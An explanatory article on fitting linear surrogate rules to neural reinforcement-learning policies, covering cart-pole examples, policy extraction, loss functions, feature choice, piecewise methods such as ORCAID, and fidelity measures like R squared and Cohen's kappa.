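# Linear surrogates of neural policies: when a simple rule matches behaviour and when it fails

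## What a linear surrogate of a policy is

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In much current work, a neural network stores what the agent has learned, taking in numbers that describe the agent's situation and producing an action. The network may perform very well, but it has thousands or millions of internal weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do by reading them. One option is to leave the network unchanged and look for a surrogate, a much simpler rule that gives nearly the same answers. A linear surrogate is about the simplest kind. It is a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as speed or distance to a goal, with weights that researchers fit to the network's own decisions. A person can read such a rule, calculate its output by hand and sometimes prove things about it.

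### The cart and the pole

In the cart-pole problem, a pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and the task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents a version that researchers commonly use as a first test. The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. The *action* is a fixed-force push left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

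A *policy* is a function that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in its environment, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, and the *return* is the total reward over the rollout. Researchers often discount later rewards, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For the cart, the undiscounted return is the number of steps before the run ends, with a maximum of 500.

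A policy also settles which states it will meet. A steady one spends its rollouts with the pole close to vertical and hardly ever sees a lean of ten degrees, while a clumsy one sees that lean in every rollout, shortly before the end. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write this down as a recursion. If π is the policy and P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a in state s′ leads to state s, then the probability of being in s at step t is

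dₜ(s) = Σ P(s′, π(s′), s) · dₜ₋₁(s′), summed over all states s′.

The average of dₜ over the steps of the run is the *visited distribution*, the share of time the policy spends in each state. Because the sum includes π, different policies generally have different visited distributions, even on the same cart and track.

### The weighted sum

Suppose first that the action is itself a number. Bastani and colleagues use a cart of this kind, where the policy sets the sideways force. The surrogate is then a single expression,

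g(s) = b + w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s),

in which the f's are *features* (numbers computed from the state), the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The features can be the state's own four numbers or anything worked out from them. The square of the pole's angle is a perfectly good feature, and the rule that uses it still counts as linear, because the word describes how the features combine.

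With a fixed menu of actions the surrogate needs one sum per action, and it takes the action whose sum is largest. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a rule of this form for a car that has to rock itself out of a valley. The car can push left, coast or push right, and its state is a position p and a velocity v:

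- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is at position −0.5 and moving right at 0.05, the three sums are −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The third is the largest, so the car pushes right.

Where there are only two actions, nothing matters except which sum is larger, so one can subtract one from the other and look at the sign. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, publish rules of this sort for the cart and pole. They trained three networks with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) and collected 100 rollouts from each. Their route to the weights is roundabout. They computed how much each feature contributed to each decision, using Shapley values, a credit-sharing formula from game theory. They then grouped the states by those contributions, located points on the border between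 "left" and "right", and ran a linear regression through the border points. Kohler and colleagues fit their linear rules to the network's actions by ordinary linear or logistic regression, and the product has the same form. For the DQN network the rule of Li and colleagues is to push left if

−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018

is above zero, and right otherwise. Here x is the cart's position, ẋ its velocity, θ the pole's angle in radians and θ̇ its angular velocity, with positive numbers meaning "to the right".

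Take a cart slightly right of centre (x = 0.1) and moving right (ẋ = 0.3), with the pole leaning right by about three degrees (θ = 0.05) but already swinging back (θ̇ = −0.3). The sum is −0.029, so the rule pushes right. All four weights are negative. The negative weight on position seems counterintuitive, because it favours pushing a cart that is already too far right even further right. But the push tips the pole to the left, and the cart can then move left to stay under it. People find such rules attractive because a reader can work this out from five numbers.

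The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, extracted decision trees from networks that sorted cases into classes, such as patients with and without heart disease. Several earlier methods had needed a special architecture or training procedure, or had assumed that each hidden unit works like an on-off switch. Their algorithm, TREPAN, queried the network as a black box, so it could in principle work on any opaque classifier. They also scored *fidelity*, how often the tree gives the same answer as the network, separately from accuracy, how often the tree's answer is correct. Bastani and colleagues brought the approach to reinforcement learning under the name "policy extraction". They too extracted trees, mainly because they wanted policies simple enough to verify, for example by proving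 that a paddle never misses the ball in a toy version of Pong. Kohler and colleagues later extracted some 40,000 policies, fitting linear rules, trees and small networks side by side.

### Local surrogates, reward-trained policies and probes

The rules above are *global* because each uses one set of weights for every state under consideration. The linear explanation that most people in machine learning meet first is LIME, which is local. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to explain a single output of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching parts of it off, such as by dropping words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to those outputs. Each copy counts in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original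 and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood, so distant copies hardly count.

Applied to the cart, a local method of this kind might give very different weights when the cart is about to run off the track and when it stands in the centre with the pole tipping, and neither set would be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature can matter a great deal overall but very little near one case, or the other way round.

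The two kinds are mathematically similar. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the best linear surrogate of a network as the weighted sum with the smallest expected squared difference from the network's output over a given domain. LIME also minimises a squared difference, and differs only in which cases count and how much. A global surrogate is always global over some collection of states, and changing that collection may change the best weights even if the network stays the same. For a policy, the usual collection is the states reached in its rollouts, which are a sample from its visited distribution.

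A linear policy trained directly on reward is not a surrogate, because there is no network for it to be faithful to. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained such policies by random search over the weights. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, their method learned from as little experience as the best methods of the time. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, had already trained linear policies that performed competitively with neural networks on widely studied control tasks. Li and colleagues call this the direct route to a readable policy, and extraction from a trained network the indirect one. Both routes produce a rule of the same form. A good rule trained on reward shows that the task has a good linear solution, but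 not whether any particular network has found it. A surrogate is judged only by how well it matches its network, so if the network pushes the wrong way in some state, a good surrogate does too.

*Linear probes* cause more confusion, because they are also linear rules fitted to a network after training. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the activations (the output values) of each layer of an image network. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. A probe measures how well a linear rule can recover a given piece of information from a layer. In the cart example, a probe could test whether the pole's angular velocity can be recovered from the network's second layer. A surrogate instead predicts the policy's action from features of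 the state, without using the layers' activations.

The difference matters because classifiers of the kind Alain and Bengio study end in a linear map from the last hidden layer to the output, as policy networks very often do. A linear rule on those final activations would reproduce the network perfectly but tell us nothing, because the difficult part is computing the activations. A close linear fit is informative only when a person can understand how the features are computed from the state.

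### Logged replay and live replay

Researchers can compare a surrogate with its policy in two ways, which can give different results. In *logged replay*, they take states from the policy's rollouts, compute the surrogate's action in each and count how often it matches the policy's. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) used this method in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, which studied agents that play Atari video games. For each game they recorded 25 rollouts, with between 0 and 24 idle steps at the start to vary the opening, then fitted a decision tree to part of the data and tested it on the rest. For Breakout, the tree's predictions matched the agent's actions about 92 per cent of the time.

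In *live replay*, the surrogate chooses the actions in place of the network it approximates. Li and colleagues tested each of their three cart rules this way for ten episodes, and all three kept the pole up for the full 500 steps.

The two procedures differ in how a mistake affects later states. In logged replay, a wrong push lowers the surrogate's score by one mark but doesn't change the next state, which is the one recorded after the network's push. In live replay, the wrong push moves the cart, and the surrogate makes its next decision from wherever the cart has gone. Logged replay therefore draws its states from the distribution the policy visits, and live replay draws them from the distribution the surrogate visits. A rule that agrees with the network in 99 per cent of logged states would make about five wrong pushes in a 500-step rollout if it erred at the same rate. These may all be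 harmless, or one may leave the pole past saving a few steps later, and the percentage alone is not enough to determine which.

### Three claims a surrogate may support

People who publish a surrogate may claim that it predicts the policy's actions, that it can replace the policy, or that it shows how the policy selects actions. These claims are easy to confuse.

Prediction is the most modest use of a surrogate. An engineer who wants to know which way the cart's network will push next needs a rule that agrees with the network in states like those it will meet. Replaying logged states from fresh rollouts through the rule gives direct evidence of whether it does.

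Whether a surrogate can replace a policy depends on the results it gets, which have to be tested by live replay. The distinction between explaining a model and replacing it also matters outside reinforcement learning. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* separates using a surrogate to explain a car-insurance pricing model from using it as the pricing model. The second use may appeal to insurers because some of their software handles simple formulas more easily than machine-learning models. A surrogate can replace a policy successfully without being good at predicting its actions. Li and colleagues' rule for the PPO network is to push left when −0.193x − 0.523ẋ − θ − θ̇ + 0.0014 is above zero. In the state worked through above, with the pole leaning right and swinging back, this comes to +0.075, so the PPO rule pushes left where the DQN rule pushes right. Both rules scored 500. Judged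 by return, the PPO rule would therefore work well in place of the DQN network, but that doesn't mean it would predict that network's pushes.

The claim about how the policy decides concerns its *process*, the computation that leads from state to action. Sieusahai and Guzdial list this as a research question separate from accuracy and from success on unseen rollouts. They also state the intuition that a sufficiently strong surrogate will capture the agent's decision making, but that step needs an argument. A network might, for example, estimate where the pole will be a few steps ahead and push against that forecast. Near the vertical, the forecast is roughly a weighted sum of the present angle and angular velocity, so a linear surrogate would fit the pushes closely without containing a forecast. Neither agreement in a log nor a perfect score in live replay can show whether the network works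 that way. To find out, researchers have to change the inputs and compare the responses, or look inside the network.

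## Choosing features and fitting the rule

Researchers settle much of what a rule can show before they calculate its weights. To fit the rule, they run the policy, record rollouts, and compute the features and note the policy's output in each recorded state. They then find the weights that reproduce those outputs most closely and test the rule on rollouts they kept out of the fit. These steps are not difficult, but the obvious way of doing several of them gives a misleading rule.

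### Recording the policy

Rollouts sample states unevenly. Nearly all the states recorded from a steady cart policy are similar, so a surrogate fitted to the raw record mostly fits those states. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) balance the sample before fitting. They cluster the recorded states, draw clusters with equal probability, add a little random noise to the drawn cluster's average state, and query the network for its action at the resulting state. The noise also supplies states slightly off the policy's usual path, which a surrogate will reach after a few errors of its own.

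The number of clusters can matter a great deal. On a pendulum task, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that their surrogate's reward ratio was 92 per cent with 15 clusters and 68 per cent with 5, with nothing else changed. A ratio of 100 per cent means that the surrogate earns as much reward as the network.

Researchers also have to decide which output to record. If the action is a number, such as a force, they record that number. If the policy selects from a fixed set of actions, they can record either the action it selected or the probability it gave to each. The probabilities carry more information, because a record of selected actions shows only "left" whether the policy gave "left" a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

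Some networks produce no probabilities. A DQN instead estimates a *Q-value* for each action, the return expected after taking it, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Green and Sheppard fit surrogates to these estimates in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*. However, a surrogate that fits the Q-values closely may not choose the same actions. When the pole is steady, both actions have high Q-values that differ only slightly, so a surrogate can estimate both quite accurately and still rank them in the wrong order. Consistent with this, when Green and Sheppard simplified their surrogates after training, the Q-value predictions moved closer to the network's or stayed about the same, while the effect on play was mixed to negligible.

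The test data should consist of whole rollouts. Neighbouring states in a rollout are almost identical, so if researchers shuffle all the states together and set a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test state will closely resemble one in the training data. A flexible surrogate can then score well by memorising, whereas a single weighted sum has too few weights to memorise much. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested both kinds of surrogate on the pendulum. One of their baselines was Cubist, a program that fits if-then rules with a weighted sum in each. When they limited it to one rule, and so to a single weighted sum, its mean squared error was 0.201 on the training data and 0.203 on the test data. A deep decision tree had errors of 0.017 and 0.037. The tree was far more accurate, but its error roughly doubled on unseen data. The linear rule did equally badly on both, so more data of the same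 kind would hardly have helped, and it needed different features or a different form.

### Two losses

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly the surrogate fits, and fitting means finding the weights that make it smallest. Suppose there are N recorded states and the policy's action in state sᵢ is the number aᵢ. The usual choice is least squares:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − b − w₁f₁(sᵢ) − … − wₙfₙ(sᵢ))².

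Linear algebra gives the best weights directly. If the action consists of several numbers, such as torques at six joints, each number gets its own weighted sum.

With a menu of actions, *softmax regression* turns the sums gₖ(s), one for each action k, into probabilities:

pₖ(s) = exp(gₖ(s)) / Σₘ exp(gₘ(s)).

The loss compares these with the policy's own probabilities π(k | s):

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ π(k | sᵢ) log pₖ(sᵢ).

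If researchers have recorded only the chosen action, they set its probability to 1 and the others to 0. With two actions, this is ordinary logistic regression. In the previous section, the sums for the car in the valley were −1.45 for pushing left, 0.60 for coasting and 0.85 for pushing right. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 5, 41 and 53 per cent. If the network pushes right in that state, the state adds −log 0.53, or about 0.63, to the total before averaging.

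Adding the same amount to every action's sum leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the actions' weights matter. In that rule, the weight on velocity is 22.592 for coasting, 8.237 for pushing right, and lower still for pushing left. As the car moves faster to the right, pushing right therefore becomes more likely relative to pushing left, but coasting becomes more likely relative to both.

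The overall size of the weights can also mislead. When a linear rule reproduces every recorded choice, multiplying all its weights by ten lowers the loss without changing the choices. The loss therefore has no minimum, so software usually adds a small penalty on large weights. The surrogate's apparent confidence then comes largely from the penalty and is weak evidence about the policy.

Replacing softmax regression with least squares on the action numbers, then rounding the result, can select the wrong action because least squares treats arbitrary labels as quantities. Suppose that in some game action 2 is "left", 3 is "fire" and 4 is "right". The policy goes left when a target is one unit to the left (x = −1), goes right when it is one unit to the right (x = 1), and never fires. The best line through these points is 3 + x. When the target is straight ahead (x = 0), the line gives 3 and the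 surrogate fires, although firing is not halfway between going left and going right.

With more than two actions, fitting action numbers by least squares is a mistake because renumbering the actions changes the fit. A softmax fit is unaffected by renumbering. Least squares is harmless with two actions, since the surrogate's output only has to fall on one side or the other of the midpoint. Even when the actions have a natural order, such as left, coast, right, least squares assumes that they are equally spaced, which softmax regression does not.

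### What the features decide in advance

A surrogate can only use the information in its features. If the features are position, speed and angle, a person can say what each weight means. Wabartha and Pineau (2024) note in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* that an interpretable model is of limited use when its inputs are not interpretable, so they work with simulated robots whose inputs are physical variables. A network's own embeddings (the lists of numbers it computes internally to represent a state) are not interpretable in this way, even if a linear rule on them fits well. Raw pixels have the same problem, because a reader can't learn anything about a ball from a weight of 0.3 on the brightness of one pixel it happens to pass over.

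For Atari games, Kohler and colleagues used a version of the environments that replaces the screen with numbers describing the objects on it. Pong has 20 of these numbers and the submarine game Seaquest has 180. These inputs make a readable rule possible, but separate software has already located the objects. The rule therefore describes how the action depends on the objects, but not how the network gets from pixels to objects.

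The choice of features also determines whether a linear rule can fit at all. In the pendulum task, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum in one go, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth until it reaches the top, and then hold it there. The state consists of the cosine and sine of the angle from upright, and the angular velocity. The single weighted sum from Cubist reached a reward ratio of only 47 per cent, possibly because it has only one weight on angular velocity. That weight would have to be positive while the pendulum hangs, so that the motor pushes with the motion to build up the swing, and negative near the top, so that the motor pushes against the motion to stop it. If we add the product of angular velocity and cosine as a feature, a single negative weight on it produces both behaviours, because the cosine is 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, though the product takes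 some thought to interpret.

Memory is harder to supply. Suppose the sensors on a cart balancing a pole report the cart's position and the pole's angle, but neither velocity. A good policy can compare the present reading with the last one to work out which way the pole is swinging. A surrogate that receives only the present reading cannot, and fitting it to more data will not help. If the policy pushes left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent in moments that look identical to the surrogate, no fixed choice can match it more than 60 per cent of the time. Green and Sheppard acknowledge that their surrogates have no short-term memory and may perform worse when part of the state is hidden. They tested them only on problems where the full state is visible.

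One remedy is to add features that describe the past, such as the previous reading, the previous action or a running total. This works when researchers know roughly which past information the policy uses. When they don't, they can fit a model with its own memory. Nicoletti and Celani do this for living organisms in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (PLOS Computational Biology, August 2026). Their model has a small number of discrete internal states. New sensory information can move it from one state to another, and its current state determines which actions it takes. They infer the whole model from recorded behaviour, without prior knowledge of the organism's internal mechanism or its environment.

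Nicoletti and Celani first tested the method on artificial agents, where they knew the right answer, and recovered the agents' behaviour exactly on non-trivial tasks. They then fitted models to rats that had to accumulate evidence before choosing and to mice that made decisions under uncertainty in changing environments. Very few internal states were enough to reproduce the animals' behaviour with high accuracy. A linear surrogate leaves out these internal states. In an evidence-accumulation task the right choice depends on the balance of all the cues so far, so a rule based on the latest cue alone would miss most of the evidence. Nicoletti and Celani also say that their models reveal the computation behind the decisions. The evidence for this is weaker in the animals than in the artificial agents, because nobody can check the animals' inferred states against the true ones.

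### SILVER and the border between two actions

SILVER, the method Li and colleagues used for the cart-pole task, fits only the boundary between two actions, so it avoids regression on action numbers.

The first step is to compute the Shapley values. Let N be the set of n features and C any subset of it. Li and colleagues define v(C) as the policy's average output over states that share the current values of the features in C, weighted by how often the policy visits those states. The Shapley value of feature i is

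φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summed over all subsets C without i.

The second bracket is the change in the policy's average output when feature i becomes known in addition to the features in the subset. The first bracket weights the subsets so that φᵢ is the average of this change over every order in which the features could become known. For one state, the φᵢ values add up to the policy's output in that state minus its average output.

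Each state now has a list of n contributions, which Li and colleagues treat as a point in space. They run k-means clustering, with as many clusters as there are actions, to group states whose features contribute to an action in similar ways. Then they look for points about equally far from the centres of two clusters, where the policy should be nearly indifferent between actions. They store each state with its contributions, so they can look up the state each point came from. These border states have no target value for the final regression to predict. Li and colleagues appear to have predicted angular velocity from the other three features, because its weight is exactly −1 in all three printed cart rules.

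It is unclear whether using Shapley values improves the rule, because Li and colleagues compare their rules only with the original networks, and not with a logistic regression fitted to the same states. They tested only two problems, one with four features and one with two, both with two actions, and leave larger problems and continuous actions to future work. Larger problems would take much more computation, because the exact formula needs v(C) for every subset of features. The cart has 16 subsets per state, and a game with 20 features would have more than a million, although sampling can approximate the result. The number of borders between actions would also grow, from one for two actions to 153 for the 18 actions of Seaquest.

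The second problem was the car in the valley, without the option to coast. Li and colleagues report that the rules from the PPO and A2C networks did better than the networks, while the rule from the DQN network did slightly worse. The printed A2C rule pushes left when 0.003x − ẋ − 0.12 is above zero, where x is position and ẋ is velocity. In the standard version of this environment, positions run from −1.2 to 0.6 and speeds never exceed 0.07, so the expression is at most −0.048. The rule would therefore always push right, and the engine is too weak to get the car out of the valley that way. The printed PPO rule, 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3, has the same problem. Perhaps Li and colleagues rescaled the features before fitting, or changed the environment. Either way, readers need to know the units of a published rule's features to use it.

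### Fewer features and fewer directions

A weighted sum of 180 features is linear, but nobody can take it in. The standard way to shorten it is to add an *L1 penalty* to the loss,

L + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where λ sets the price of a weight. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight already is, so weak ones reach zero and drop out. A penalty on squared weights pulls less and less as a weight shrinks, and generally leaves all of them in.

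Suppose the features are uncorrelated, the features and the policy's output each have a variance of 1, and L is half the least-squares loss. A penalty with λ = 0.1 then changes unpenalised weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0. This removes the third feature but makes the other two weights too small, so researchers often use the penalty only to choose features and then fit again without it. When features are correlated, the choice among them can be close to arbitrary. When the policy chooses among several actions, the penalty may remove a feature from the sum for "left" but keep it in the sum for "right". Removing the feature entirely requires a penalty on all its weights as a group.

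Features need a common scale before their weights can be meaningfully compared or penalised. In Li and colleagues' DQN rule for the cart, position has a smaller weight than angle (−0.5 against −1.09) but can have a larger effect, because position can reach 2.4 before the run ends and angle only about 0.21 radians. At those limits, position changes the sum by 1.2 and angle by about 0.23. A penalty on the raw weights would still be most likely to remove position, because its weight is the smallest.

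Researchers repeat the fit for many values of λ and plot fidelity against the number of features. In the example above, the best one-feature rule reproduces 64 per cent of the variance in the policy's output, two features reproduce 73 per cent, and three reproduce 73.25 per cent. Most readers would stop at two, since the third adds so little. The curve also flattens well short of 100 per cent, so a linear rule can't reproduce the remaining quarter of the variance, however many of these features it uses.

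Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead use *backward elimination*. They start with all the features and remove one whenever its weight is tiny or its removal barely raises the error. They first scale every continuous feature to run from 0 to 1, so that their weights are roughly comparable.

Another way to compress a rule is to keep all the features but combine them into a few directions. Each direction is a weighted sum of features, and the surrogate uses only the values of these sums. This removes the most weights when there are many actions. A full linear rule for Seaquest, with 180 features and 18 actions, has 3,240 weights besides the constants. If all the actions share two directions, 360 weights define the directions and 36 combine them into a score for each action. However, each direction may mix all 180 features, and a reader has to work out what the mixture means.

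It is safer to choose directions by how well they predict the policy's output than by how much the recorded states vary along them. Principal component analysis, the most common method, picks the directions with the most variation. Under a steady cart policy, the pole's angle hardly varies even though the pushes depend on it, so an analysis in raw units could discard the angle and keep the cart's slow drift along the track. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use principal components only to speed up part of their search, and they convert the result back to the original features.

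### Several linear pieces

If one weighted sum isn't enough, researchers can divide the states into regions and fit a sum in each. Many policy networks already have this form. A network built from linear layers and ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, is exactly linear within each region of states where the same units are active. But a useful surrogate needs far fewer regions than these networks typically use. Wabartha and Pineau found that even a small network of this kind used about 950 different linear functions in a run of 1,000 steps, so almost every step had its own set of weights.

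Green and Sheppard's surrogates, linear model U-trees, divide the states with yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time and estimate the Q-value with a weighted sum at the end of each branch. They also asked whether some networks are easier to copy than others. For each of three control problems, they trained a network to a target score, saved it, and trained it for at least another 1,000 episodes before saving a second version that also met the target. They then measured how well each version tolerated noise in its observations. In most cases, the surrogate's play was closer to the network's when the network tolerated noise better. A surrogate always makes small errors, and these matter less when the policy it copies can tolerate them.

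ORCAID allows each question to involve several features, so a border between regions can run at any angle. To find a border, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues draw many candidates through randomly chosen states, fit a least-squares rule on each side, and keep the candidate with the lowest total error. If that error is too high, an evolutionary search adjusts the border. They repeat this within each region, then merge neighbouring regions when one rule fits both nearly as well as two separate rules. They tested the method on nine control problems, with three trained networks per problem and three surrogates per network, and ran each surrogate for 1,000 episodes.

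The table gives reward ratios for four of the problems. The inverted pendulum is a cart and pole whose policy can apply any amount of force. The single sum is a Cubist model with one rule. Size is the number of non-zero coefficients plus the number of conditions a reader would have to go through.

| Problem | Single sum | ORCAID | ORCAID size | Decision tree | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
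| Inverted pendulum | 101% | 84% | 19 | 85% | 848 |
| Pendulum | 47% | 92% | 59 | 93% | 1,625 |
| Lunar lander | 42% | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 |
| Mountain car | 32% | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 |

For the inverted pendulum, a single weighted sum is enough, and there is no sign that extra regions help. The larger surrogates score lower, but their standard errors are about ten points, so the difference may be due to chance. In the other three problems, a single sum loses more than half the reward. For the mountain car and the pendulum, a few regions recover most of that loss, and the surrogate remains small enough to read. One mountain-car surrogate has only two weighted sums, although describing where each applies takes more space than the sums themselves.

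ORCAID's advantage over decision trees was greatest on a pole with a second pole on top of it, where it reached 103 per cent with a size of 146, while the tree reached 5 per cent with a size of 4,147. ORCAID did less well on the half-cheetah, a simulated runner with 17 state variables and 6 joint torques. With a size of 3,215, it reached 78 per cent according to one of the paper's tables and 84 per cent according to another. That is much smaller than the network it imitates, which has about 129,000 weights, but 3,215 coefficients are still too many for a person to read. There is only indirect evidence that people would find the smaller surrogates readable. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues counted parameters and asked six language models to rate the surrogates, but left a study with human readers for later.

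Wabartha and Pineau's HyperCombinator has a number of linear sub-policies chosen in advance, and a separate gating network picks one of them at every step. They trained it directly on reward, so it is not a surrogate. On a standard set of simulated robots, the average normalised score was 0.81 with 8 sub-policies, 0.85 with 64, and 0.87 for an ordinary network trained with the same algorithm. This suggests that many of these tasks have good solutions with very few linear sub-policies, but not that eight would closely imitate the ordinary network.

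The score doesn't reflect how hard the gate is to interpret. The gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, with more than two million weights in total, and Wabartha and Pineau say that its choices are not transparent. A reader can see how the chosen sub-policy computes the action but not why the gate chose it. A feature with zero weight in every sub-policy may still affect the action, because it is also an input to the gate. ORCAID's borders at least use the same features as its rules.

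### Linear rules against trees and small networks

Kohler and colleagues compared the policies they had extracted, which also included trees with slanted borders, to see whether one form was generally best. The tasks ranged from the cart and pole to simulated robots and Atari games.

To compare such different policies, they needed a measure of interpretability that didn't depend on a policy's form, so they rewrote each one as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, and measured how long it took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. The time stands in for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can rank policies differently. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves reaches any decision in six comparisons, but takes far longer to read in full. Trees came out as more interpretable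 than small networks when measured by time, but a network could come out as more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

No form of policy gave the best trade-off between interpretability and reward on every task. A small neural network was best for the lunar lander, and a tree was best for Pong. Simpler policies did not always earn less reward. On the lunar lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game. Both measures of interpretability are proxies, and running time does not measure whether a person understands what the features mean. Kohler and colleagues also did not test sparse linear rules, which might have done better on both measures than the full ones.

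Kohler and colleagues tried to predict how interpretable a good policy would be from facts about the task, and the number of state features was the most important predictor on both measures. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 features, and the half-cheetah, which has 17, but none of the simple policies of any form solved Seaquest, which has 180.

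## Measuring how well the surrogate matches

Researchers choose a fidelity score based on what the policy outputs. R squared suits a policy that outputs a quantity, such as a force. If the policy picks from a fixed set of actions, action agreement and Cohen's kappa measure how often the surrogate picks the same action, with kappa correcting for chance agreement. A divergence measures how much the policy and surrogate differ in the probabilities they assign to those actions.

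### R squared

Take N test states. Let aᵢ be the policy's action in state sᵢ, g(sᵢ) the surrogate's, and ā the policy's average action. Then

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ − g(sᵢ))² / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)².

The numerator is the surrogate's squared error, and the denominator is the squared error of a rule that ignores the state and always outputs ā. A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate that does only as well as the constant rule scores 0. *When stakes are high* (2020), which fits readable surrogates to a black-box insurance model, gives the range as 0 to 1. R² always falls in that range for a least-squares fit scored on its own training data, but on new states it can be negative, because the surrogate can do worse than the constant rule.

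The denominator in R² scales the error relative to the variance of the policy's output. The single weighted sum from the previous section, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested on the pendulum, had a mean squared error of 0.203 on test data. That error gives an R² of about 0.80 if the policy's torque has a variance of 1, but only about 0.19 if the variance is 0.25.

For the same reason, R² can drop even when the surrogate's errors are no larger. Suppose its root-mean-square error is 0.5 on every set of states. R² is then 0.75 on a set where the policy's output has a standard deviation of 1, but 0.31 on a set where the standard deviation is 0.6.

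Squaring also makes large actions dominate the score. If a policy mostly makes tiny corrections and occasionally applies a large force, a surrogate that reproduces the large forces can score close to 1 even if many of its corrections are in the wrong direction. Similarly, when the action consists of several torques, the joint whose torque varies most can hide errors in the others, so each joint needs its own score.

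*When stakes are high* also reports correlations between surrogate and model. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a surrogate that always applies half the policy's force has a correlation of 1 with the policy. Its R² is only 0.75 if the forces average zero, and half the force may not be enough to keep a pole upright.

### Action agreement and chance

For a menu of actions, the usual score is the share of states in which policy and surrogate choose the same one. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, score surrogates of game-playing networks this way:

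agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{g(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)},

where g(sᵢ) is now the surrogate's chosen action, π(sᵢ) is the policy's, and 1{…} equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

If a driving policy brakes in 2 per cent of states and drives on in the rest, a surrogate that never brakes agrees with it in 98 per cent of states. But the surrogate gives no information about when the policy brakes, which is probably what a reader most wants to know.

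Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if the policy and surrogate chose actions independently, each with its observed frequencies. It is calculated by multiplying the policy's share of each action by the surrogate's share and adding the products. For the surrogate that never brakes, Pₑ = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98. This equals Pₒ, so κ is 0.

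Two surrogates can each agree with a policy in 98 per cent of states but make different errors. Suppose the policy brakes in 20 of 1,000 states. One surrogate also brakes in 20 states, but only 10 of them match the policy's, so it misses 10 and brakes wrongly in 10. Another brakes in 40 states, including all 20 of the policy's, so it misses none and brakes wrongly in 20.

| Surrogate | Policy's braking states it catches | Agreement | κ | AC1 |
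|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 0 of 20 | 98% | 0 | 0.98 |
| Brakes in 20 states | 10 of 20 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Brakes in 40 states | 20 of 20 | 98% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column shows Gwet's AC1, which some statisticians prefer to kappa. Kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, even if the two raters almost never disagree, which Feinstein and Cicchetti described as a paradox in 1990. The middle surrogate would have a kappa of 0.96 with the same error rate if the policy braked half the time. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and stays stable. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study in which two language models label research papers, reports both measures for this reason.

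That stability is a drawback when evaluating a surrogate, though. The rule that never brakes has an AC1 of 0.98, so AC1 does not distinguish it from the rule that catches every braking state. Kappa is useful here because it is sensitive to the rare action, as long as readers don't compare its values between policies that brake at very different rates.

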